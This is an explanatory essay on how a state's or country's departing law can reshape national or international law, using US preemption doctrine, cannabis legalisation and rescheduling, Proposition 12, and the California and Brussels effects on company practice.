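# Whether One Jurisdiction's Rules Can Change National or International Law

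## When one jurisdiction's law departs from the wider one

States and countries sometimes pass laws that depart from national or international law. Colorado licenses shops to sell marijuana, a drug that US federal law bans. California requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm, a subject on which Congress has passed no law. Such laws bind only within the borders of the place that made them. Some still lead to changes in national law, a treaty, or what companies do across a continent. Others have no effect elsewhere, or prompt a national law that overrides them.

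The *wider regime* is the set of higher-level rules that bind a jurisdiction: federal law for a US state, or treaties and accepted practices for a country. A *permissive departure* allows something the wider regime forbids, as Colorado's marijuana licences do. A *stricter departure* requires more than the wider regime does, or regulates something the wider regime doesn't, as California's AI law does.

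Colorado's drug licences depend on federal officers, while California's AI law depends on companies. A Colorado licence removes only Colorado's penalties. Selling the drug there is still a federal crime, so a shop stays open only as long as federal officers leave it alone. They mostly do, partly by choice and partly because there are too few of them. The law professor Marks (2026) points out in *Disentangling Drug Rescheduling, Decriminalization, and Legalization* that the Drug Enforcement Administration could never close every state market. Federal law doesn't forbid what California's AI law demands, so that law works without federal restraint as long as companies comply. They could instead leave the state, sue, or ask Congress to override it.

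Federal inaction helps both permissive and stricter departures, though the risks differ. Any federal prosecutor can act against a permissive departure from its first day under existing law. Opponents of a stricter one must win a lawsuit or get a statute through Congress to overturn it, and both usually take years.

### Preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law is "the supreme Law of the Land", so when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, courts apply the federal one. Lawyers call this *preemption*. The US Supreme Court explained in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) that the clause gives Congress no extra power and only settles which law prevails. Preemption requires a federal law, so a state law faces little risk of it until Congress legislates on the same subject.

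Sometimes Congress preempts in so many words. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of airlines, so that states could not re-regulate what Congress had just freed. That is express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption from what Congress did, and Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress from its own research service, divide the inferred cases into two groups:

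- **Field preemption.** Federal regulation is so complete that it leaves states no room. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Supreme Court found that federal rules on registering foreigners filled the field, which shut out even state rules identical to the federal ones.
- **Conflict preemption.** A person cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change an approved label, while a state's injury law in effect required a stronger warning. The state law lost.

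The Court has rejected the argument that the drug maker in *Bartlett* could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug in that state, as Adkins and colleagues note. This matters when a jurisdiction's law is stricter than the wider one, because companies must then either comply with it or leave that jurisdiction's market.

The obstruction test is the least predictable part of the doctrine, because judges have to work out what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court threw out a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints. It did so even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving liability under state common law. In areas that states have traditionally governed, such as health and safety, courts are supposed to find preemption only if Congress clearly intended it. According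 to Adkins and colleagues, the Supreme Court has applied this presumption against preemption inconsistently.

Congress also decides whether states may set stricter standards than its own. A *floor* lets stricter state laws stand. The federal hazardous-waste statute, for example, allows states to impose "more stringent" requirements. A *ceiling* displaces them. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) the Supreme Court used that clause to strike down California's rules on how slaughterhouses handle pigs. The slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules, but a ceiling bars additional state requirements even when they are compatible with the federal ones.

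### What Congress cannot order states to do

Congress can override a state's law, but it cannot order the state to regulate or to carry out a federal program. The Supreme Court developed this *anticommandeering rule* in three main cases, two of them in the 1990s. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a federal requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not require local police to run background checks on handgun buyers.

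*Murphy*, the third case, concerned sports betting. A 1992 federal statute forbade states to "authorize" it, without making betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalised it in 2012 and lost in court. In 2014 the state instead repealed its own bans on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued again. Their best argument was that the earlier cases involved orders to act, while this statute only prohibited states from acting. The Court called that distinction "empty", because an order to keep a ban controls a legislature as much as an order to pass one. The justices also gave practical reasons for the rule, saying that voters should know which government to blame for a law and that Congress should have to pay for enforcing its own policies.

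The rule partly protects states that permit what federal law prohibits. Congress may punish marijuana sellers itself, but it can't make Colorado punish them or lend its police to help. Lawyers disagree about how far this protection extends to a state that licenses sales as well as repealing its ban. Soon after the ruling, Vanderbilt University's *The Implications of Murphy v. NCAA for State Marijuana Reforms* predicted that it would help protect state legalisation from preemption. Marks thinks licensing is harder to defend than decriminalisation alone, because it sets state rules for conduct that federal law prohibits and so could be challenged as obstructing that law.

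When a state's rules are stricter than federal law, *Murphy* limits how Congress can preempt them. A valid preemption clause has to regulate private people or companies, either by restricting them or by giving them a right, and a bare instruction to state legislatures does neither. The clause's effect matters more than its exact wording. The airline statute reads like an order to the states, but the Court in *Murphy* treated it as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules.

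### State laws that burden other states

A strict state law can be challenged as unconstitutional even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states may do to each other's trade. Lawyers call this limit the *dormant Commerce Clause*, and its modern test was a case about pork.

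California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018, with about 63% in favour. It bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the farmer confined the breeding pigs so tightly that they could not lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers who have no vote there. They sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

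At its core, the doctrine bans protectionism, so a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian farmers the same as everyone else, so they proposed a different rule, under which a state law should almost always fall if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this rule (NYU, *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry*, 2023). Almost every state law has effects beyond the state's borders, so such a broad rule would have threatened many ordinary laws.

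As a fallback, the producers argued that the law failed the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan were willing to balance, but thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The other four justices would have let the claim proceed. California won five to four, but no majority agreed on the reason. Because Barrett agreed with those four that the alleged burden was substantial, a challenge to another state law whose benefits are easier for a court to measure could succeed.

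Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, argues that courts should drop the balancing test and ask only whether a state discriminated on purpose. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of a state's internet law should depend partly on whether online services can reliably identify which state a user is in, because a service that can do this can follow each state's law for that state's users. A rule about how a company builds a product is harder to confine to one state, because it applies before the product has any users.

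*Harris* and *Ross* both concerned California rules on the treatment of pigs that went beyond federal law. California lost in 2012 because Congress had set a ceiling for slaughterhouses, and won in 2023 because Congress had set none for farms. The pork industry therefore asked Congress to set one. On 30 April 2026 the House passed a farm bill, by 224 votes to 200, with a section overriding Proposition 12 and a similar Massachusetts law. The section's wording fits the form that *Murphy* requires, because it would give producers "a federal right to raise and market" their livestock across state lines, according to The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown*. The Republican chairman of the Senate's agriculture committee supported the aim but doubted that any Democrat would vote for it, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Bridges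 (2026) reported in *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now* that the committee's June draft left the section out. Proposition 12 was still in force in late August.

### Treaties

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sounds as firm as the Supremacy Clause. It forbids a country to justify breaching a treaty by citing its own law. The narrow exception covers countries that joined a treaty in manifest violation of their own rules on who may commit them.

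A US court can refuse to apply a state law that conflicts with a federal one, but no international court has a general power to strike down a country's statutes. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between countries that have accepted its authority. A law that breaches a treaty stays in force at home, and the other parties to the treaty can protest, retaliate within limits, or put up with it.

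Three UN treaties, the first from 1961, require their members to limit drugs such as cannabis to medical and scientific use. Marks concludes that state legalisation has put the United States out of compliance, and the treaties' monitoring board considers legal non-medical supply in general to be a violation. The state markets have nevertheless continued to operate. The United States is internationally responsible for the state laws, but the anticommandeering rule prevents Congress from ordering the states to repeal them.

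A treaty's terms can allow for differences in domestic law. The 1961 convention makes each country's duty to punish drug offences "subject to its constitutional limitations", so a country that relies on that clause is not breaching the treaty. Changing the terms afterwards is much harder, because countries that reject an amendment generally stay bound only by the old text. Departures from treaties therefore tend to affect international law more slowly, as other countries tolerate and copy them. A practice can become binding custom if enough countries follow it and accept it as law.

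### Four kinds of shift

People who say that one state "changed national policy" may mean any of several things.

People who say that one jurisdiction changed the wider law may mean that companies or the public now behave differently, though no higher law has changed. Under Proposition 12, for example, any farmer in the country who wants to sell pork in California must meet the state's animal housing rules, as Tidgren explains in *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*, but Congress has still set no national rule on the subject. Or they may mean that officials have stopped applying a higher law that remains on the books, as federal prosecutors have largely done with state-licensed marijuana.

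The most visible kind of shift is in legal text, when a legislature, an agency, a court or a conference of treaty members changes the words or strikes them out. New Jersey achieved this in *Murphy*, where the justices struck down part of the 1992 federal betting statute and then the rest, because they found it could not stand without that part. This was about as complete a victory as a departing state can have, but it depended on a constitutional flaw that most federal laws don't share.

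When the text does change, it matters whether the new version keeps or weakens the originating jurisdiction's rule. If the House farm bill had become law, Proposition 12 would have led to a national rule on farm animals that abolished California's own. Someone counting federal laws that followed state laws would still have recorded it as a success for California.

None of these shifts proves that the first jurisdiction to act caused it. New Jersey became the third state to run a lottery in 1970, and ten more states had one within five years. The later states may have copied the early ones, or tried to stop their residents from spending money on tickets next door. They may also have needed revenue for the same reasons as New Jersey and chosen a lottery independently. The dates fit all of these explanations, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as wording copied from earlier laws,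 lawmakers' stated reasons, or a comparison with states that had the same need for revenue but no neighbour with a lottery.

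## Permitting what the higher law forbids: cannabis in the United States

In 1996 California voters passed Proposition 215, which let patients use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. Federal law made no such exception. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and Congress had put marijuana, like heroin and LSD, in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III, which also includes ketamine and anabolic steroids. By then forty states had legalised medical marijuana, and Congress had still not changed the drug's schedule.

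### How a state legalises a federal crime

A state starts by removing its own penalties, which the anticommandeering rule leaves it free to do. The federal ban remains, so the practical effect depends on who had been enforcing the law. State and local police make about 99 of every 100 marijuana arrests, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a states' rights group that cites FBI statistics. Other counts roughly agree. State and local police made more than 204,000 marijuana arrests in 2024, according to NORML's *Marijuana Arrests Comprised Nearly Half of All Drug-Related Arrests* (2025). The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) made 2,576 in the 2020 fiscal year, according to *Federal Marijuana Arrests Continue To Drop Amid Legalization Movement* (Jaeger, 2022). The ratio is about eighty to one, though the years differ and other federal agencies also make arrests.

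The DEA could not have replaced the state police. It had about 4,400 agents, or one for every 170 state and local officers, according to Brookings' *Marijuana Policy and Presidential Leadership*. The Tenth Amendment Center quotes an estimate that investigating and raiding every dispensary in Los Angeles alone would have taken 40 per cent of the agency's annual budget. So when a state stops arresting people for marijuana, most marijuana arrests there stop. According to NORML's figures, marijuana accounted for less than 5 per cent of drug arrests in 2024 in nine states with legal possession, including California and Michigan. Illinois was an exception, at over a third, although it legalised adult use in 2019.

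In *On the Limits of Supremacy*, the law professor Mikos (2009) argued that the states had won the conflict over medical cannabis, although most commentators at the time thought the federal government had the upper hand because the Supreme Court had upheld its ban. Mikos concluded that the anticommandeering rule prevented Congress from preempting the state medical laws or most of the regulations that went with them. In the thirteen states that then had such laws, they were the law that people actually lived under. Mikos thought the argument would also apply to other state laws that were more permissive than federal law, including those on sports gambling, where the Supreme Court reached a similar result nine years later in *Murphy*.

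Federal lawyers could have sued to strike down a state's licensing system, and some of them might have won. The Brookings paper explains why winning would have done federal enforcement more harm than good. Colorado could have responded by keeping its repeal of state prohibition and dropping its regulations. Its residents would then have grown and shared marijuana without state inspection, and the DEA would have had far too few agents to stop them.

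Legalisation also gives more people a stake in the cannabis market. California was considering full legalisation in 2009 partly because it hoped to tax the sales during a budget crisis, as Vanderbilt University's *Legalizing a federal crime* (2009) recounts. Once a state has issued licences, a federal crackdown means that shop owners lose their businesses, patients lose their supply and the state loses its tax revenue. State officials who once had no stake then have a reason to defend the market, and federal officials have a reason to accommodate them.

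### Accommodation without a change in the law

Eight states had medical marijuana laws by 2000, according to *The Past—and Future—of Federal Marijuana Enforcement* (Trumble and Kasai, 2017). In California, one of these states, federal agents destroyed six marijuana plants that a patient, Diane Monson, was growing at home. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to a drug that nobody had sold and that had never left California. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six to three in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), because home-grown marijuana could in total affect the national market.

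In *Raich*, the Court counted at least nine states that allowed medical cannabis. The federal government clearly won the case, but the ruling left California's Proposition 215 in force and gave the DEA no more agents. By 2009, thirteen states allowed medical cannabis.

That year Deputy Attorney General David Ogden sent federal prosecutors a memo advising them not to focus on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance" with state medical marijuana laws (quoted in Teaching American History, *guidance regarding marijuana enforcement*). The memo set priorities but gave nobody a defence in court. Three years later Mikos (2012) counted sixteen states with medical marijuana laws and still described the federal position as zero tolerance.

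Voters in Colorado and Washington went further in November 2012 and legalised marijuana for any adult. Ogden's successor, James Cole, responded in August 2013 with a memo listing eight enforcement priorities, including keeping marijuana away from minors and out of states that still banned it (Congressional Research Service, *State Marijuana Legalization Initiatives*). A state could therefore lower the risk of federal action by regulating its market well.

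At the end of 2014, Congress attached a condition, known as a *rider*, to the Justice Department's budget. It forbids the department to spend money on preventing states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Congress has renewed it in every budget cycle since. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court read the rider as barring prosecutions of people who follow those laws. The rider does not protect adult-use sales, and it does not make medical sales legal under federal law. If Congress let it lapse, prosecutors could charge people for what they did while it was in force, as long as the time limit for bringing charges had not run out.

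The *McIntosh* judges added in a footnote that states "cannot permit what federal law prohibits". Blackman (2016) objected in *The Supremacy Clause Does Not Prohibit States from Legalizing Controlled Substances* that this was not exactly correct, since a state can legalise cannabis under its own law.

In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew Cole's memo in a one-page memo of his own and left federal prosecutors in each district to decide for themselves. Trumble and Kasai had counted 29 states that allowed medical cannabis in 2017, eight of which also allowed adult use. There were 33 medical states by the time Shapiro and Larosiere published *High on Federalism* (2019). DEA marijuana arrests fell from 8,215 in 2010 to 2,576 in 2020. The pandemic contributed to the fall in 2020, since federal arrests of all kinds dropped by 81 per cent between March and April that year, but there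 was no sign of a crackdown after Sessions's memo. The shortage of agents and the number of legal states seem to have protected the industry more than Cole's memo had.

### A federal category that depends on a state licence

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the rescheduling order on 22 April 2026. The order, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), puts two categories in Schedule III: marijuana products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved as medicines, and marijuana "subject to a state medical marijuana license". All other marijuana stays in Schedule I, so two identical plants can be in different federal schedules because only one of the growers has a state medical marijuana licence.

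The order also relies on the states in its details. A business that wants to operate legally must register with the DEA, and its state licence is "conclusive evidence" that state law allows what it does. The federal registration can't go beyond the state licence. If the state suspends or revokes that licence, or lets it expire, the DEA registration is suspended automatically. The DEA accepts a state's patient certificate in place of a prescription. It also accepts the state's rules on security and disposal, and most of its labelling rules. Blanche justified this reliance by finding that state systems had shown "a sustained capacity" to protect the public and keep the drug out of illegal channels.

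Moving a drug between schedules normally takes a formal rulemaking, in which the government weighs eight statutory factors and opponents can demand a hearing. Blanche avoided this by using 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1), a section of the Controlled Substances Act that applies when a treaty in force in October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug. The attorney general must then put the drug in whichever schedule he thinks best meets the treaty obligation, without the usual findings or procedures. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires control of cannabis, and Blanche used that requirement as his authority to loosen the restrictions.

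The treaty limits cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, and Blanche cited that limit when he confined the order to approved medicines and medical licences. The treaty requires a government agency to buy the whole cannabis crop, so under the order each registered grower sets a nominal price, the DEA buys the harvest at that price, and the grower buys it back for the same amount plus a fee.

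For many businesses the biggest gain is lower tax. Section 280E of the federal tax code denies ordinary deductions to anyone trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs. Suppose a shop has $1 million left after paying for its stock, and spends $800,000 of that on rent, wages and other costs. Its profit is $200,000, but under Section 280E it owes 21 per cent corporate tax on the full million, or $210,000. With normal deductions it would owe $42,000. Section 280E does not cover Schedule III drugs. In April the Treasury announced that it would issue guidance on the change, and said it expected the change to have "significant positive tax consequences" for medical marijuana businesses (Cannabis Law Report (2026)). Blanche also encouraged the Treasury to consider relief for past years.

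This requires federal registration. Businesses that applied within about sixty days of publication could keep operating under their state licences while they waited for an answer. Rodríguez reports in *Federal Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Cannabis Supply Chain Deadline* that the DEA has received about 7,100 applications. Some of the pressure to apply came from Oklahoma, which wrote to its medical marijuana businesses threatening sanctions, including loss of their state licences, if they failed to register federally, as Trela (2026) describes in *The Realities of Rescheduling Medical Cannabis*.

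### What remains illegal or in dispute

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia allow adult use, but the order does not cover those sales. Many shops and growers there supply both the medical and adult-use markets, so they now have to separate medical stock, income and expenses from the rest to claim the tax benefit. A second proceeding could move all marijuana to Schedule III. The DEA held hearings on it in the summer of 2026, and the two sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, as Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. The judge's recommendation is pending. The House Appropriations Committee has approved a clause that would stop the Justice Department from spending money on rescheduling, though Congress dropped similar language from the previous year's budget.

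*Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that adult-use sales would remain a federal crime even if marijuana were moved entirely to Schedule III. A medical dispensary can comply with the Controlled Substances Act and still violate a separate federal statute that prohibits putting a drug into interstate commerce without FDA approval. The FDA has approved a few drugs derived from or related to cannabis, but it has never approved marijuana itself.

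Medical operators are also challenging how the DEA applies the order. In guidance issued on 30 October, the agency told businesses that had applied on time to build compliant supply chains by 29 November. They were to stop trading with any company that had neither registered nor applied on time, even one with a valid state licence. Three groups of operators sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that the DEA had added new requirements without proper rulemaking. The DEA claimed that its guidance had "changed nothing" (Angell (2026), in *Marijuana Companies File New Briefs In Challenges To DEA's Rescheduling Restrictions*). Utah, North Dakota and West Virginia, all led by Republicans, supported the operators and warned that the guidance would break up their medical markets.

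On 25 November the court paused that trading restriction for businesses that had applied on time. The pause is narrow, according to National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026). The judges have not ruled on whether the guidance is lawful. A late applicant can keep its customers for now but gains no federal permission to operate, and the pause does not expressly cover companies that have already registered. Gilmore's *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know* (2026) notes that in California the pause does not affect the DEA's show-cause orders or a gap in patient documentation.

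Opponents of legalisation want the same court to strike down the whole order. They include the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a drug-testing trade association, and the states of Nebraska and Indiana. Louisiana joined them and then withdrew (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Challenge And DEA Hearing*, 2026). The remaining challengers argue that Blanche had no right to skip the rulemaking and the hearing. On 9 September the court refused to suspend the order during the case. The challengers filed their main brief on 24 November, calling the order an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*, 2026). Under the parties' proposed schedule, final briefs are due on 19 February 2027 (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026).

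The opponents have a serious case. The treaty requires control, and marijuana was already under federal law's tightest control. Blanche relied on a 1972 Justice Department opinion that the section is not limited to newly listed drugs, and the DEA had used the section in 2018 to put a cannabis-derived medicine in Schedule V. But in 1977 the D.C. Circuit itself held that, where more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty, the DEA must still ask the health department for a scientific evaluation. Blanche answers that the health department had already supplied one in 2023. The court must first decide whether any of the opponents has suffered the concrete injury needed to sue. One lawyer who hopes the order survives expects it to fall if any of them has (Mondaq's *Medical Marijuana In Schedule III Survives Its First Major Challenge*).

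There is also some retreat among the states, though more among officials and campaigners than voters. Nebraska and Indiana are suing to reverse a federal concession to other states. In November 2026 Idaho's legislature asked voters to give it the sole power to legalise marijuana, and about two-thirds refused. On the same day Massachusetts held the first statewide vote on ending legal adult-use sales, in a market the industry values at $1.65 billion a year. Repeal lost by 75.6 to 24.4 per cent with about 91 per cent of votes counted, according to High Times' *How to Lose 3 to 1 and Call It a Win*. The repeal campaign's backers have named Maine as their next target, but their petition there has not yet qualified for the ballot.

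### Did the states cause the federal change?

Public opinion, a federal health review and two presidents also pushed towards rescheduling, and any of them might have changed federal law without the states. Mallinson and Hannah argue in *The More Things Change with Marijuana Policy (Nationally)* that the states were central to reform and also reflected wider changes. Their argument is historical, and nobody can observe a United States in which California voted no in 1996. But the rival explanations lead to different predictions about what the federal government would do, and those can be compared with the order.

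Gallup found majority support for legal marijuana in every annual reading from 2013 to 2025, and that shift in opinion, the obvious common cause, must have helped both state campaigns and federal reformers. But it doesn't explain the order's contents very well. Gallup's majorities were for legal marijuana in general, so if national opinion had driven the change directly, one would expect a vote in Congress or some relief for adult use. The order gave relief only to businesses with state medical licences. The timing also fits poorly, because sixteen states had medical laws by 2012, before that run of majorities began. State legalisation may itself have changed opinion by showing people in other states what a legal market looked like, but the polls alone can't show how much.

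The health review explains more. In August 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services recommended Schedule III for marijuana, after finding that it had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II. Blanche wrote that he chose the schedule closest to those findings. But the review itself depended partly on the states. To decide whether marijuana had an accepted medical use, the department first asked whether licensed health professionals had widespread experience with it under state-authorised programmes. Without those programmes there would have been little experience to count. MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes* (2026), a press release from a drug developer that is suing over the order, complains that officials introduced this test partway through the review. It cites testimony from a senior FDA scientist that marijuana "would not have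 passed" the older test. If that is right, the states had an even larger role in the review.

Expert advice had also failed to change federal law in the early 1970s, when President Nixon's own Shafer Commission recommended decriminalising marijuana. No state had a licensed marijuana industry at the time. MDMA, another Schedule I drug, offers a later comparison. Its supporters sought FDA approval through clinical trials, but their effort was set back in 2024 by questions about the trials. Marijuana reached Schedule III without FDA approval. MMJ, which has spent years developing cannabis medicines through the federal process, now argues in court that the order favours state-licensed competitors that did not go through that process.

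Presidential decisions mostly explain the timing. Joe Biden ordered the review in October 2022, and his Justice Department proposed Schedule III in May 2024. The proposal then stalled until Donald Trump told the attorney general in December 2025 to complete it quickly. Without Trump's order, the change would probably have come later, or perhaps not at all. But two presidents from opposing parties wanted it, and when each acted, legal medical markets already existed in most of the country, including many states run by Republicans.

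Officials' stated reasons are the most direct evidence. The Justice Department (2026) said that its order recognised "the longstanding regulation of medical marijuana by state governments". Officials can be selective about their reasons, and Blanche had a legal motive to praise the state systems because the treaty requires licensing and record-keeping. Even so, he could not have based a federal registration scheme on state licences if the states had not been issuing them. The states created the industry that the order covers and most of the rules that it adopts, although they did not choose the timing or the schedule.

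They also took a long time to do it. The first federal memo came thirteen years after Proposition 215, Congress's first limit on federal enforcement after eighteen, and the first change in marijuana's schedule after thirty. Blanche's main finding was that state systems had "matured significantly" since 1996, which could not have been said in 2000, when eight states had medical programs. Throughout, the businesses were committing federal crimes, protected only by memos and an annual budget clause, and many paid tax on money they had already spent on rent and wages. A state that needs federal law to change within a few years could not rely on this route.

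## How a strict rule in one large market becomes company practice elsewhere

A strict law can spread through companies even if no other government copies it. A company that sells in fifty states may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to follow a different rule in each state. The strictest rule then becomes a *de facto standard*, which companies follow even where the law does not require it.

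### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel described this pattern in 1995, and it became known as the *California effect*. He argued that trade could push standards up as well as down. Critics of globalisation were warning at the time of a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. California has a large market, and its voters tend to favour strict consumer and environmental rules. Businesses must meet those rules to sell there, and they have a reason to build everything to California's standard because a single design is cheaper to produce in bulk.

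The law professor Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the European Union. A later version of the argument, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions under which one jurisdiction can set rules for companies worldwide:

1. It has a market too large for most companies to give up.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce what they write.
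3. It prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell in laxer markets too.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move. A bank can shift capital to a country with looser rules, but a carmaker cannot move Europe's drivers.
5. Companies cannot easily split their production between strict and lax markets, because law, technology or cost prevents it.

Earlier scholars had mostly measured a country's influence by the size of its market. Bradford uses the other conditions to explain why the EU, rather than another large economy, sets so many rules for companies abroad.

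Bradford also separates the spread of company practice from the spread of law. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide while other countries keep their own laws. In the *de jure* effect, those countries adopt the EU's rules into their own law. Company practice can lead to new law, because exporters that have paid to meet the EU standard have a reason to ask their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals. According to Bradford, though, the law often doesn't change. Much of global business follows EU rules on competition, privacy and food safety, although the United States has kept different ones.

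Scholars disagree about how many rules can spread this way. Bradford cites earlier work, some of it by Vogel, that confined the California effect to a small group of environmental laws and largely excluded rules about how a product is made. Bradford thinks the effect applies much more widely, and that the stricter regulator's rules always prevail where the conditions hold. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because the fifth condition already assumes that companies have no good way to make different versions of a product for different markets. Whether they have one depends largely on cost.

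### One version or two

Suppose a jurisdiction passes a rule that adds a cost *c* to each unit of a product. A firm sells *q* units inside the jurisdiction and *r* units outside it. Designing and running a second version would cost the firm a fixed amount *F*.

If the firm applies the strict rule everywhere, it pays *c* on every unit, or *c*(*q* + *r*) in total. If it makes two versions, it pays *c* only on the units it sells inside, plus the fixed cost, or *cq* + *F*. Both totals include *cq*, so that part cancels out, and one version is cheaper when:

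*c* × *r* < *F*

The firm uses one version if upgrading the units that didn't need it costs less than running a second version. Suppose *q* is 1 million units, *r* is 9 million and *F* is $60 million.

| | *c* = $5 | *c* = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict version everywhere | $50 million | $200 million |
| Two versions | $65 million | $80 million |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |

Below $6.67 a unit (*F* divided by *r*), the company sells the strict version to the whole market, and above that it sells it only to customers inside the jurisdiction.

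The firm can also leave the jurisdiction. If it earned a profit of *m* on each unit there before the rule, leaving costs it *mq* but avoids the whole cost of complying. It therefore leaves when *mq* is less than the lower of the two totals in the table. The firm stays if its profit per unit there was more than $50 with *c* at $5, or more than $80 with *c* at $20.

A larger *q* makes the firm less likely to leave, but it affects the choice between one version and two only if *r* also changes. When other jurisdictions copy the rule, units move from *r* to *q*. Suppose copying raises *q* to 4 million and cuts *r* to 6 million. The firm will now keep a single version at a cost of up to $10 a unit, instead of $6.67. With *c* at $5, a profit of just over $12.50 a unit is enough to keep it in the market. A rule that was too expensive to spread through companies alone may therefore spread once a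 few other governments adopt it.

The calculation assumes that prices and sales stay the same. Some buyers elsewhere may pay extra for the stricter version, which makes it cheaper to sell one version everywhere. A firm that expects more places to adopt the rule may also not want to pay for a second version it would soon scrap. A firm that expects a repeal may delay complying even where the rule applies. The same comparison applies to frontier AI models, though both costs are harder to estimate.

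### California's permission to differ

California's vehicle emission rules have had about sixty years to spread. In 1959 the state's legislature ordered health officials to set limits on exhaust, and during the 1960s state agencies wrote the country's first vehicle emission standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Congress passed its own vehicle emissions law in 1965 but did not expressly preempt the states, and carmakers then faced the prospect of many different state standards. In 1967 Congress responded by barring every state except California from setting emission standards for new vehicles. The bar is now section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act.

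Members of Congress gave two main reasons for the exemption. California had unusually severe air pollution, and it had started work on the problem about a decade before the federal government, so the rest of the country could learn from its experiments. Senator George Murphy of California said the state would "act as a testing agent", in remarks that Judge Beryl Howell quotes in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

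To use the exemption, California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The state must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the Act's section on federal vehicle standards. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and, according to Howell, has denied only one in full.

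In 1977 Congress added section 177, which lets other states adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. Manufacturers must have two years' notice, and the states' standards must be identical to California's, so a carmaker never has to meet more than two sets of emission standards.

New York adopted California's vehicle standards from the 1993 model year, Massachusetts from 1995, and Pennsylvania and Maine from 2001. By May 2025 seventeen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 per cent of new light-duty registrations in the US and 25.4 per cent of heavy-duty ones. California alone had 11 per cent of US sales of new cars and light trucks, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022), so nearly three-quarters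 of the light-duty share came from places that had chosen to copy California's law, as Congress allowed.

### Federal cars and California cars

Carmakers built some cars only to the federal standard. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* explains that the two sets of rules let them make either "federal cars" or "California cars". In 1993 a federal court in New York noted that dealers in states that adopted California's standards could sell only California-certified vehicles. That restriction would have had little effect if every car in the country already qualified. For at least some models, then, upgrading the cars sold elsewhere must have cost more than making a second version.

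The rules also let carmakers vary which models they sell in each state. Some of California's limits apply to the average across a manufacturer's fleet, and regulations from the California Air Resources Board (2021) let a company calculate its average over California and the adopting states together. The company can sell more of its cleaner models in those states and a dirtier mix in states that haven't adopted California's rules.

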